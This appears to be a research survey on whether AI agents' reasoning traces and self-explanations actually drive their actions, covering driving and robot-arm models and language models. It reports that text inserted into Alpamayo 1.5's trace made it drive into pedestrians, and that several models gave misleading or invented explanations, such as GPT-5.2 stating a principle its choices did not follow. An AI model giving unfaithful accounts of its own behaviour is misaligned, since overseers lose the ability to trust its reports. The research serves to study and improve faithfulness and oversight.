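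Transplanting reasoning between scenes requires a matched control, because moving text could disturb the network regardless of what the text means. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes such a test on agents that work in text. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another. The two decisions had led to different actions in 396 pairs and to the same action in 396 control pairs. With about 90% of the transplanted reasoning in place, the agent's preferred action matched that reasoning in 98.5% of the control pairs and 68.9% of the mismatched pairs. The agent usually followed the reasoning, but the prompt still had some influence.

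### How VLADriveBench scores agreement

VLADriveBench, which Nguyen and colleagues at Uber released in June 2026, scores the agreement between trace and movement on speed only. Three language models read each trace and vote on what it tells the car to do. The same words call for different things at different speeds, since a car that is barely moving can't "maintain speed to follow the lane" without accelerating first. The rule therefore gives each instruction a set of acceptable changes:

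| The trace calls for | Up to 1 m/s | 1 to 5 m/s | 5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining speed or speeding up | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate or maintain |
| Slowing down or stopping | decelerate or maintain | decelerate | decelerate |

"Keep a safe distance" counts as slowing down if the car would reach the vehicle ahead within two seconds, and as maintaining speed otherwise.

The planner's target speed also maps to a set of actions. Above 1 m/s, a target more than 10% higher than the current speed counts as accelerating, and one more than 10% lower counts as decelerating. A smaller rise counts as maintaining or accelerating, and a smaller fall as maintaining or decelerating. Trace and movement agree if their sets overlap. The score weights every metre of road equally so that a long wait at a red light doesn't dominate it.

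This rule is lenient, but small fluctuations in the target speed can still decide the result. If a car is travelling at 3 m/s and its trace reads "slow down", a target of 2.9 m/s agrees with the trace, while 3.1 m/s doesn't. Between 2 and 4 m/s, Alpamayo's target stayed within the 10% margin in nearly every case, whatever the trace called for. ORION's target agreed with 96.5% of traces that called for acceleration and 85.7% of those that called for slowing.

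Alpamayo 1.5 scored lowest, at 13%, when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it brakes early and is already crawling while its trace still calls for braking. The rule may also lower the score, because the target is for the next control step, a tenth of a second later. At 3 m/s, slowing by 10% in that time would take firm braking, at 3 m/s², so gentle braking could count as maintaining speed.

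### ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 with substituted text

Before changing any words, the researchers re-inserted each model's own trace. For Alpamayo, this exactly reproduced the stored keys and values and the path. ORION's paths differed by less than two millimetres after three seconds. Any larger change must therefore come from the new words, not the procedure.

The table shows how much farther (+) or less far (−) each model planned to travel on an empty city road. ORION's figures cover the next three seconds and Alpamayo 1.5's cover the next two.

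| Substituted text | ORION (m) | Alpamayo 1.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace, re-inserted | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Road clear, accelerate | +0.172 | +0.083 |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.187 | −0.346 |
| Red light, stop | +0.220 | not tested |
| Stationary car in the lane, stop | not tested | −0.391 |
| A trace ORION wrote as it slowed down | −0.426 | not tested |
| The same trace with its words shuffled | −0.417 | not tested |
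| "depicts", repeated 150 times in each answer | −3.716 | not tested |

Before ORION plans a path, it writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision. It planned to go farther when the text contained an instruction to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. It slowed down when given a trace it had written itself, even though the decision in that trace was to keep its speed and follow the lane. At many steps, changing the objects and the decision made no difference to the slowing effect, but changing the description of buildings and weather did. Shuffling the words left the effect almost the same. The researchers found that much of the effect came from the word "depicts", which ORION used in every trace on that road. Three repetitions of the word lengthened the planned path, and 150 shortened it by almost four metres.

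The researchers also ran closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the car encounters next, unlike in the open-loop tests in the table. When ORION was given the text about a pedestrian in its lane, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 m/s.

Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's reasoning text affects the path, but through something other than its meaning. They call the reasoning epiphenomenal, although that word normally means having no effects. The difference is unimportant for a passenger reading the trace, because the words don't explain the driving in either case. ORION's words and actions most likely show high agreement because the images cause both.

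Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the replacement text, and the pattern held on a second road. The small changes added up in closed-loop driving. After 5.9 seconds with text describing a stationary car that wasn't there, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did without that text. A written instruction to accelerate made no clear difference over the same period.

Its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, responded in the same directions, but its braking effects were about a sixth to an eighth as large. The researchers credit the reinforcement learning used to align Alpamayo 1.5's words and actions. That is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so this comparison can't show which change was responsible.

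### When the obstacle is really there

On an empty road, little in the images contradicts the text, so Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and kept inserting a trace saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car stopped every time without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped in every trial despite the inserted text.

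The researchers conclude that text can override what the cameras show only if the obstacle isn't too conspicuous. Even with so few trials, the difference between the pedestrians and the stopped car is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two pedestrian positions, four crashes against three, could easily be. A car differs from a person in more than size, so the test doesn't establish that visibility alone caused the different results.

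These tests all ran in CARLA, where the unfamiliar images may give the text more influence over Alpamayo than it would have on a real road. The researchers therefore treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper limits and expect only the direction of the effects to carry over. When Manalu and colleagues edited the text on real recordings, Alpamayo 1.5 also responded to changes of meaning, which supports that expectation. Unfamiliar images can't explain ORION's results, because ORION learned to drive in CARLA.

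### A correct trace with the wrong instruction

Driving models mostly react to what is on the road. A robot arm also receives an instruction, which can disagree with its reasoning trace. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DeepThinkVLA follows the instruction or the trace. The tests used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks. Because the tasks share one scene, the image can't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate, and only language determines the goal.

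Their edit was an object-name swap that replaces every mention of an object with the name of another. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Applying it to the instruction, the trace or both gave four conditions, with 600 episodes each:

| Condition | Instruction | Trace | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | written by the model | 97.3% |
| B | correct | names swapped | 76.5% |
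| C | names swapped | written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| D | names swapped | the one the model writes from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The main result comes from comparing C with D, which use the same wrong instruction and the same starting positions. For D, the researchers first gave the model the correct instruction and the current images, kept the trace it wrote and discarded its action. They then had the model choose an action from the images, the wrong instruction and that trace, so the correct goal could affect the arm only through the trace. Success was 47.8 percentage points higher in D than in C, which shows that the trace is a mediator in this setting. Success rose on all ten tasks, with gains ranging from 10.0 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 86.7 for turning on the stove.

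The written trace isn't the only way language affects movement. Condition D still scored 38.0 points below A, though the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may have affected the arm directly, or its conflict with the trace may have disrupted the network's output. The method of insertion may also have contributed, because it doubled the markers that open and close a trace. When the researchers re-inserted an unedited trace at one moment of one task, the first movement changed by up to 0.024, a quarter of its largest component. VLADriveBench's equivalent control showed no meaningful difference. The extra markers don't name an object, so they can't explain why the arm went back to the right task, but they could have changed the size of the effect. Testing the wrong instruction with an empty trace would have helped separate the effect of removing a wrong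 trace from that of supplying a right one, since D's gain combines both.

The effect is smaller in condition B because the instruction still named the right object. As with the person and the red light, either the instruction or the trace may be enough. In five closely examined episodes of turning on the stove under B, the robot failed in the two where the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and it went for the cream cheese both times. It succeeded in the three where the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there. Five episodes prove little, but they suggest that a wrong name misleads the arm mainly when the named object is present.

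In an earlier round of tests, the same edit to the trace lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three LIBERO sets, where the scene makes more of the task clear. It also lowered scores more than any of the six other edits, which included shuffled sentences, reversed direction words and random tokens. Trinh and colleagues also cite a test of another robot-arm model, GraspVLA, in which the instruction and trace didn't match. GraspVLA completed the task described in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

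### Copying a decision and following an argument

A trace can change an action simply because it states the answer. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model from the carmaker Li Auto that navigates underground car parks. The model's F1 score for choosing the right direction was 72.1% with its own trace, 11.8% with a fixed trace that didn't fit the scene, and 16.8% when the researchers randomly reversed the direction words in its own trace.

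They take the last result to mean that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and not surface wording. The example traces suggest a simpler explanation, that the model copies the last direction mentioned. The traces end with a sentence such as "the navigation decision is to turn right", and the model then outputs "turn right". Copying would produce the same collapse. A better test would remove the stated decision and reverse the evidence, such as the direction the exit sign points.

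The same edits had little effect on a second task, in which the model plotted a path to a target. The average error grew from 1.83 to 2.00 metres with the unrelated trace and to 1.88 with the reversed words. So the text can determine the choice of direction but contribute little to the details of the movement.

### A model that never wrote a trace

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, the study with the mirrored motion history, also compared driving models trained on different versions of a dataset, each with some information removed. The full dataset covers about 50,000 real driving situations, with reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 wrote from the recorded scene and the human driver's path. The scores below are out of 100 and cover the first three seconds of driving.

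| Images | Trace | Text on motion and route | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| no | no | yes | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| yes | yes | no | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Models with and without a reasoning trace planned equally well, but removing the text about the car's motion and route made planning much worse. The researchers conclude that the trace is a by-product and doesn't drive the plan.

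The table supports a weaker claim. The model without a trace never learned to write one, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model that uses a trace loses it. Two models can reach the same score by different means, and one of them could rely heavily on its trace. In the third row, a model that couldn't see the road did just as well, so extrapolating the car's motion was enough to score highly. Since the benchmark doesn't reward looking at the road, it is unlikely to reward reasoning about it.

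The attention figures are also mixed. In the last layer, 27% of the planned path's attention went to the text about motion and route, 19% to the trace and under 2% to the images. In earlier layers, the trace got more attention than the motion and route text. The mirrored-history test is the better evidence from this study.

### Correcting the trace while the agent acts

Most replacement tests insert wrong text, but Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, made the text more accurate. Their system, TRUST, is a second network that takes in the images and the reasoning trace so far and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. When the estimate falls too low, TRUST shifts the choice of the next word toward words that raise it. The driving or robot model is unchanged, so any change in behaviour must come through the text.

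With Alpamayo 1.5, the share of traces that a judge model considered correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Over 888 simulated clips based on real drives, the car's largest distance from the human driver's route fell by 5.9%. Collisions fell from 144 to 136, a change that could be chance. The paper gives more prominence to the 300 difficult clips among these, on which collisions fell from 46 to 32, so they must have risen from 98 to 104 on the 588 easier ones.

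The 11.5% gain in accuracy on the difficult clips is also harder to interpret. The researchers chose these clips because the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the route. If its driving varies between runs, the car would have done better on some of them in a second attempt even without correction. The gain over the full set does not have this problem.

Some evidence also suggests that the car did what the new text called for. On the difficult clips, TRUST led to 2.2 times as many statements about braking and 2.9 times as much total slowing after such statements.

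DeepThinkVLA gave a different result, with more accurate text but no overall gain in task success. TRUST raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its stated next actions from 68.8% to 85.9%. Task success went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with altered lighting, textures and clutter. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

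The researchers then replaced the robot's reasoning trace directly. Out of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded in 86 with its own trace, 89 with a correct one, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no trace. It also succeeded in 91 when the stated action was reversed, for example from "grasp" to "release". With so few episodes, the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points, but the results show no sign that the robot depended on accurate text.

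### Why the two DeepThinkVLA results differ

A correct reasoning trace raised DeepThinkVLA's success rate by 47.8 points in one study but did not raise it in the other, and the two studies tested different uses of the text.

In condition D, the instruction named the wrong object, and only the trace named the correct one. In the TRUST experiments, the instruction always correctly specified what to pick up, so an accurate trace could add little to the information the robot already had.

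The studies also changed different parts of the trace. Trinh and colleagues changed the object named in the trace, while TRUST mainly corrected statements about the gripper and the next action. The object names were already right 94.4% of the time, so few needed correcting. The robot has a camera on its wrist, so it can probably see whether it is holding something, regardless of the trace.

Two results are harder to reconcile. With a correct instruction, wrong object names lowered the success rate by 20.8 points in condition B, but Karnik and colleagues found 87 successes with wrong object names and 86 without. The difference is partly because B used only LIBERO-Goal, where names matter most. Averaged over all four LIBERO sets, the drop in the earlier round was about 8 points. The later study's uncertainty range extends to a drop of 5 points, so a small discrepancy remains. The edits may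 explain it, since one study swapped every mention of every object at every step, while the other left the text unchanged at any step without a suitable claim.

Together, the results suggest that DeepThinkVLA uses its trace to choose which object to go for, particularly when nothing else determines the choice, but that its actions are largely unaffected by statements in the trace about its grip. An owner could give some weight to "I am going for the stove" and very little to "I am now holding the pot".

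### Reasoning that helps only in training

Training a robot on written reasoning can improve its performance even if it writes no reasoning at run time. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same robot-arm model that used reasoning in different ways. They tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and Bridge, a set of tasks for a real arm.

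| Use of reasoning | Text at run time | LIBERO-90 success | Bridge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Writes a full trace before each action | full trace | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trained on traces, with some left out at random | none | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained to write reasoning first, then to act | none | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Saw traces in training but never learned to write them | none | 70.3% | not tested |
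| Meaningless filler tokens in place of a trace | filler | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

In simulation, a model trained on reasoning traces did as well when it didn't write one. The training had evidently improved how it represented the scene. On the real arm, writing the trace still added between 8 and 17 points. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The researchers suggest that the simulated benchmark, LIBERO-90, is narrow enough for a model to learn the reasoning completely during training, whereas the real tasks were more varied.

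Filler tokens gave the network as much extra computation as a reasoning trace, but it performed slightly worse with them. This is evidence against the idea that a trace helps only by adding computation, at least for this fairly small model of about a billion weights.

The wording of the training traces may affect how much the robot's movements depend on them. According to *ARC* (2026), a robot model trained on two common kinds of trace attended mainly to the images when choosing its movements. When the traces explained each action by its intended effect, attention to the text rose substantially. Attention alone can't show that the text influences the movements, so someone would still need to replace those traces and see whether the arm moves differently.

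### An informative trace passes on its errors

If a robot's action depends on its trace, people can read the trace to learn something about what the robot will do and why. But mistakes in the text then carry over into the action, as when imaginary speed bumps delayed Alpamayo 1.5 or a false report of a clear road led it into pedestrians. Errors of meaning in ORION's trace are fairly harmless by comparison, but the trace can't explain its driving. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and note that neither model avoids it.

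How much the trade-off hurts performance depends on whether the text is better than what the network could do without it, so mediocre reasoning can make a capable network perform worse. Lin and colleagues compared versions of their driving model at different stages of training. For the weakest version, writing a trace first raised the direction score from 63.7 to 68.9. For the strongest, it lowered the score from 73.5 to 72.1, but shorter traces limited to the relevant evidence raised it to 73.9.

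They also trained the strongest version to decide first and explain afterwards, which raised its score to 74.5. On LIBERO-90, OpenVLA succeeded 62.0% of the time without reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it explained afterwards. Because the explanation comes after the decision, a false sentence can't cause a wrong turn, but editing the sentence can't correct one either.

Keeping the trace in control of the robot's actions has benefits if errors are caught in time. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier robot whose success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when its trace was rewritten according to human feedback. TRUST, which corrects traces automatically, flagged 86.4% of Alpamayo 1.5's incorrect traces and 10.3% of the correct ones. Correcting the flagged traces made each plan take about 81% longer, which is a serious delay for a moving car.

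Nguyen and colleagues also suggest letting the trace guide ordinary driving but limiting its influence when safety is at stake. A delivery robot might follow its trace but always stop for anything within a metre. A false "path clear" could then do less harm. But the trace would still read "path clear" when the robot stopped, so the robot would also have to report that the safety stop had taken over.

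## Checking explanations given after the act

The delivery robot has already stopped when someone asks it "Why did you stop?", so a tester can't check the answer by changing its words and seeing whether the robot acts differently, as they could with a reasoning trace. The tester can instead examine how the robot produced its answer, or check whether the answer helps people predict what the robot will do next.

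The first approach suits robots that follow decision rules written by engineers and log every step, because a program can look up part of the cause in the log. A VLA's log may hold images, movements and many internal values, but none of them is labelled as a reason.

Even a good record isn't enough to answer every "why" question. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review the records used to produce robots' explanations, such as planning models, behaviour trees and ontologies. They rank these records on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: noticing which things occur together, predicting what an action will do, and working out what would have happened otherwise. Of nine typical approaches, they place six on the second rung and only three on the third. "Why did you stop instead of driving on?" is a third-rung question,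 because answering it requires working out what would have happened if the robot had driven on.

### From a behaviour tree to an answer

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the program runs through again and again. Each check or action returns a result, usually success or failure. A "sequence" runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "fallback" runs them in order until one succeeds. An engineer might write the delivery robot's tree like this:

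- Fallback: halt if necessary, otherwise drive on
  - Sequence: halt
    - Fallback: hazard check
      - Is a person ahead?
      - Is a painted line ahead?
    - Stop
  - Drive on

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, present a program that turns such a tree into a causal model and searches it for reasons. It works in six steps:

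1. While the robot runs, log every result and every change in the measurements that the tree uses.
2. For each node of the tree, create one variable for whether it ran and one for its result. An action node gets a third, for the action it chose.
3. Draw the arrows that follow from the tree's structure. For example, "Drive on" runs only if the halt branch fails.
4. Add the engineers' knowledge of which measurements each node reads or changes, and how the measurements affect each other. A measurement that changes during the run gets a new variable each time, so that no arrow loops back.
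5. Turn the question into a fact (the robot didn't drive on) and a "foil", the alternative that the person has in mind (it drove on).
6. Restore the logged values, change one variable upstream of the fact, and recompute everything downstream. If the foil comes out, the original value of that variable is a reason. If no single change produces the foil, try pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit.

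Suppose a person was ahead and there was no line. Changing "person ahead" to false makes the hazard check fail, so the halt branch fails and the robot drives on. The resulting explanation is "I stopped because a person was ahead. If nobody had been ahead, I would have driven on." The program computes what the robot would have done from the robot's own rules, so nobody has to restage the event with a person in the doorway.

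The painted line causes more trouble. If both the person and the line were there, removing only one of them in the model leaves the robot halted. But the search finds other single changes that would prevent the halt, such as making the hazard check fail, so it stops without trying pairs. Its answer, "because the hazard check succeeded", is true but almost uninformative to a passer-by. To hear about the line, a listener has to ask why the hazard check succeeded. The program would then give the person and the line together, since only removing both makes the check fail. Love and colleagues designed the program to take such follow-up questions, and one of their examples has two joint reasons of this kind.

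### What a perfect score means here

To test the search, the researchers ran a simulated robot, changed one starting value and ran it again. If the behaviour differed, they used the search to explain what the robot did at the first difference, and checked whether the reasons included the changed value. With randomly generated trees, the behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the search found the changed value every time. It also found the changed value in all 196 usable comparisons from a larger simulation, in which a robot leads a memory exercise using a tree of 33 nodes and 26 measurements.

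The search calls the same functions that the tree runs, and its model of the simulated person matched the simulator's own rules. The perfect score therefore shows that the program does what its designers intended, but not that engineers could write an equally accurate model of a real pavement. The method also assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same result, which Love and colleagues consider its biggest limitation.

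The score also counts an answer as a success if the changed value appears anywhere in it, even in a list so long that it tells a person little about which reason mattered. In the memory exercise, the search returned 9.7 reasons on average and as many as 37.

Two language models that received the same information named the changed value between 6% and 53% of the time. The lower figures come from a prompt that allowed only one reason, so comparing them with a list of up to 37 is rather unfair. When the prompt asked for several reasons, the smaller model, phi4, reached 20% and the larger, a version of DeepSeek-R1, reached 53%. Both are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models. It is still worrying that 188 of phi4's 190 usable explanations under the single-reason prompt cited a variable that didn't exist, although some of these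 were only slightly wrong names for real ones.

An incomplete causal model produces an error that is harder to notice. Suppose a low battery makes the delivery robot keep a larger safety distance, but the engineers left this link out of the model. The search can trace the robot's stop to its safety distance but never to the battery, however many follow-up questions a person asks, and nothing in the answers would reveal the gap. A tester can look for such gaps by changing the battery level on the real robot and checking whether its explanations ever account for any resulting change in behaviour.

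### When a language model phrases the record

A record such as "Hazard check = success" means little to the public, so newer systems use a language model to put it into ordinary words. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for a real TIAGo robot that helps in the home. Each of the robot's five modules has its own explainer. For example, the navigation explainer is a language model that reads filtered navigation logs, while the explainer for asking people for help adapts the causal search for behaviour trees. If a step has failed or the plan is invalid, HEXAR picks the explainer for the relevant module. Otherwise, a language model picks one to suit the question.

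The researchers created 20 situations with a known cause, such as an obstacle in the way or a robot still plugged into its charger. They varied the task and the question to get 180 explanations from each of three methods. Three of the researchers then labelled the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Named the root cause | Contained a false statement | Named the cause with nothing false | Average time |
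|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR, one explainer chosen | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers, merged by a language model | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The second row shows how rewording can add reasons. The merged explanations nearly always contained the right cause, but almost a third also contained something false. When the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was charging, HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged version also said that the robot's plan was wrong because it skipped the kitchen. The plan was fine, but the planner's explainer had falsely reported a problem, and the language model that merged the answers included it.

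HEXAR avoids this by consulting only one explainer, and it chose the right one in 179 of 180 cases. This works well when there is only one fault, as in these tests. If a robot failed to arrive both because a chair blocked the hall and because nobody answered its request for help, an answer from one explainer could easily leave out one of the causes.

A second system starts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary with logical rules for drawing conclusions. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 runs in which a person and a robot arm inspected computer drive cases together. The ontology stored each run's duration, its number of tasks, and how often the robot was unsure and needed the person. An existing algorithm wrote out the differences between the runs in each of the 153 possible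 pairs. A language model then shortened the text, cutting the most detailed comparisons from an average of 1,789 words to 132.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked whether the meaning was preserved by comparing how often each word appears in the two texts, ignoring common words such as "the". Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions. It averaged 0.71, 0.87 and 0.79 for three levels of detail, which they take as a sign that the meaning was preserved.

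Word counts can't support that conclusion. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" score a perfect 1 against each other. Added reasons also get through. Suppose the record contains the words "robot", "stopped", "person" and "ahead", once each, and the rewording adds "battery" and "low". The similarity is

4 / (√4 × √6) ≈ 0.82

which is higher than two of the three averages, although the rewording contains an invented cause. A better check lists the reasons in the final text and looks for each one in the record, then does the same in the other direction to find omissions.

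Omissions can also arise before a language model receives the record. A robot produces too much data to describe in full, so the program has to select moments. RONAR, the system presented in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang et al., 2024), selects them by detecting changes in the camera image, the joints and the task plan. The researchers tested various settings on recordings of household tasks with known failures. The best setting that discarded any frames kept about a quarter of them and captured 74% of the failures. A setting that kept only the changes in the task plan captured 57%. If the selection drops the moment when a cup slipped, even a careful language model can't report it, and may well infer another reason from the moments that remain.

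### Training an agent to depend on its own message

A learned agent has no rules to look up, but developers can train it to depend on what it reports about itself. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (NeurIPS 2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz trained an agent this way in a simulated building.

The building has a central room and four outer rooms, and each outer room contains an identical-looking duck. Every duck has a hidden tag: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. The agent receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earns a reward if it touches the right duck. It can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. After each attempt, it returns to the central room and gets a new instruction. The tags are shuffled one time in ten and otherwise stay where they were, so an agent that remembers them does better.

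Developers often give an agent like this a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's memory into a message such as "The gavagai is in the red room." Roy and colleagues call the message correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour fits it, and causally faithful if the agent goes to the blue room when a tester changes "red" to "blue".

An ordinary decoder's messages can't be causally faithful because they never reach the rest of the network. Feeding them back in as input hardly helps, because the agent's memory already contains the same information and the agent can earn just as much reward while ignoring the messages.

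Causal self-talk removes that redundancy. During training, the researchers sometimes reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode but let the agent keep its latest message. Whatever the agent had learned about the ducks since then was now available only through the message. They tried three ways of training it to use that information:

- It had to carry on and earn as much reward as it could.
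- It had to reconstruct the memory it had lost.
- It had to act as it would have acted with its memory intact.

All three methods greatly increased causal faithfulness when the message was a simple checklist giving a room for each tag. When the message was a sentence about a single tag, the reward method worked best, copying the original behaviour helped moderately, and reconstructing the memory either failed or disrupted the agent's learning. Correlational faithfulness was about the same for the ordinary decoder as for the specially trained agents, so a tester who only compared words with movements could not have told them apart.

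The result is limited because the researchers also had to reset the agent's memory to test an altered message. It shows that the agent can act on the message when it has no memory to rely on. In normal operation it has both, and the memory alone may be enough for it to choose its actions. Similarly, the trace in DeepThinkVLA had the most influence when the instruction named the wrong object.

Training also required the correct message at every moment, which is available in a simulator but not on a real pavement. The messages covered only the agent's beliefs about the ducks. A developer could save them and answer "Why did you go to the red room?" with the belief that preceded the move, but reporting the agent's goals and plans would require separate messages. Roy and colleagues expect the method to extend to goals and plans if suitable training data exist.

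### Testing whether an explanation helps with prediction

For agents that already exist, a tester can ask what an explanation is worth to somebody who wants to predict the agent. Two observers learn what the robot did in one scene, and only one of them gets its explanation. Both then predict what it will do in new, similar scenes. If the explanation is informative, the observer who has it should do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score the difference as

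G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. They call G the normalized simulatability gain. It is 1 if the explanation removes every error, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it misleads. Dividing by the room for improvement allows a fair comparison between easy and hard sets of scenes.

Suppose the delivery robot stops only at painted lines. Two observers have seen it stop at a line just as a person stepped out, and they now predict whether it will stop in 40 new scenes: ten with both a person and a line, ten with only a person, ten with only a line, and ten with neither. Without an explanation, a cautious observer expects the robot to stop if either a person or a line is present.

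| Ten scenes each | What the robot does | Prediction without an explanation | After "a person stepped out" | After "I halt at painted lines" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and line | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Person only | drives on | stops | stops | drives on |
| Line only | stops | stops | drives on | stops |
| Neither | drives on | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| Correct predictions | | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

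The false explanation scores (0.50 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −1, and the true one scores (1 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 1. This difference depends heavily on the choice of scenes. If the tester had used only the first and last kinds, everyone would have predicted every scene correctly, and the test could not have distinguished the two explanations.

An explanation can score well without giving the real cause. If the robot reacts to moving shadows, "I stop for people" will predict its behavior well on sunny days. The remedy is again to test the robot in a scene that separates the two, such as one with a person standing in full shade.

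### Results from language models without bodies

Mayne and colleagues applied the prediction test to 18 language models, which answered written questions and did not control robots. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Each new case came from the same real dataset as the original and differed from it in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, acted as observers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of cases.

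Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gain was smallest for moral dilemmas (6%) and largest for predicting diabetes (43%). Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

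Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because the models didn't always answer the same question the same way. Explanations from Qwen3-32B achieved a gain of 36%, but even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%. Robots' behavior also varies between runs, so anyone who adapts this test should first repeat each scene several times and work out the highest achievable gain.

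A result from the following month is less encouraging. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading language models an impossible data-entry task. The models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. They also had a tool that did nothing, though its description promised to reset "processing strain". After using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although no model completed the task in any of 200 runs. A useless tool with a neutral description had much less effect, so the comforting description caused most of the drop. In two of the four models, the drop persisted even when the instructions said to ignore such language.

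These were ratings of an internal state, not reasons for a decision. Szeider also leaves open whether the ratings were inaccurate or the wording changed some real internal state. Either way, the ratings did not indicate how the task was going.

The same idea gives a test for robots whose explanations come from a record. The label on a node in a behaviour tree does not affect how the robot moves. A tester could rename the delivery robot's line check "pedestrian safety check", replay the same log and ask again why the robot stopped. If the answer now mentions pedestrians, the language model is basing its explanation on the label rather than on what the check does.

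### Explanations that keep up with changed behaviour

An explanation can also go out of date. If engineers retrain the delivery robot so that it no longer halts at painted lines, it may still mention the lines in explanations it learned before the retraining. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language models, again with no robot involved.

In one study, researchers asked a model exam questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained the model to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, while penalizing any drift in its exam answers. Its answers still drifted somewhat, so some training examples no longer matched its behaviour.

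In those cases the trained model described its current behaviour 79% of the time for the hints, 82% for a task about judging people's conduct and 63% for one about refusing requests. The researchers also checked that the new behaviour wasn't simply easier for any model to describe. Without the penalty on drift, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues found that the examples must stay reasonably close to the model's current behaviour during training. They also report that when other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed to match without new examples.

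In one experiment, the researchers copied the network's internal values from one question to another and measured how far this shifted both the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that answering and explaining had come to share much of the same computation. The result may not apply to a robot that answers questions with one network and steers with another, because it would have less computation to share.

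### Could another model explain it just as well?

An agent's explanations can help predict its actions even if it has no special knowledge of itself. Anyone who sees a car stop at a red light can explain why it stopped and use that explanation to predict other stops. The agent may likewise be relying on general knowledge of why cars stop.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then measuring the gain again. The table covers the three strongest models in each family.

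| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

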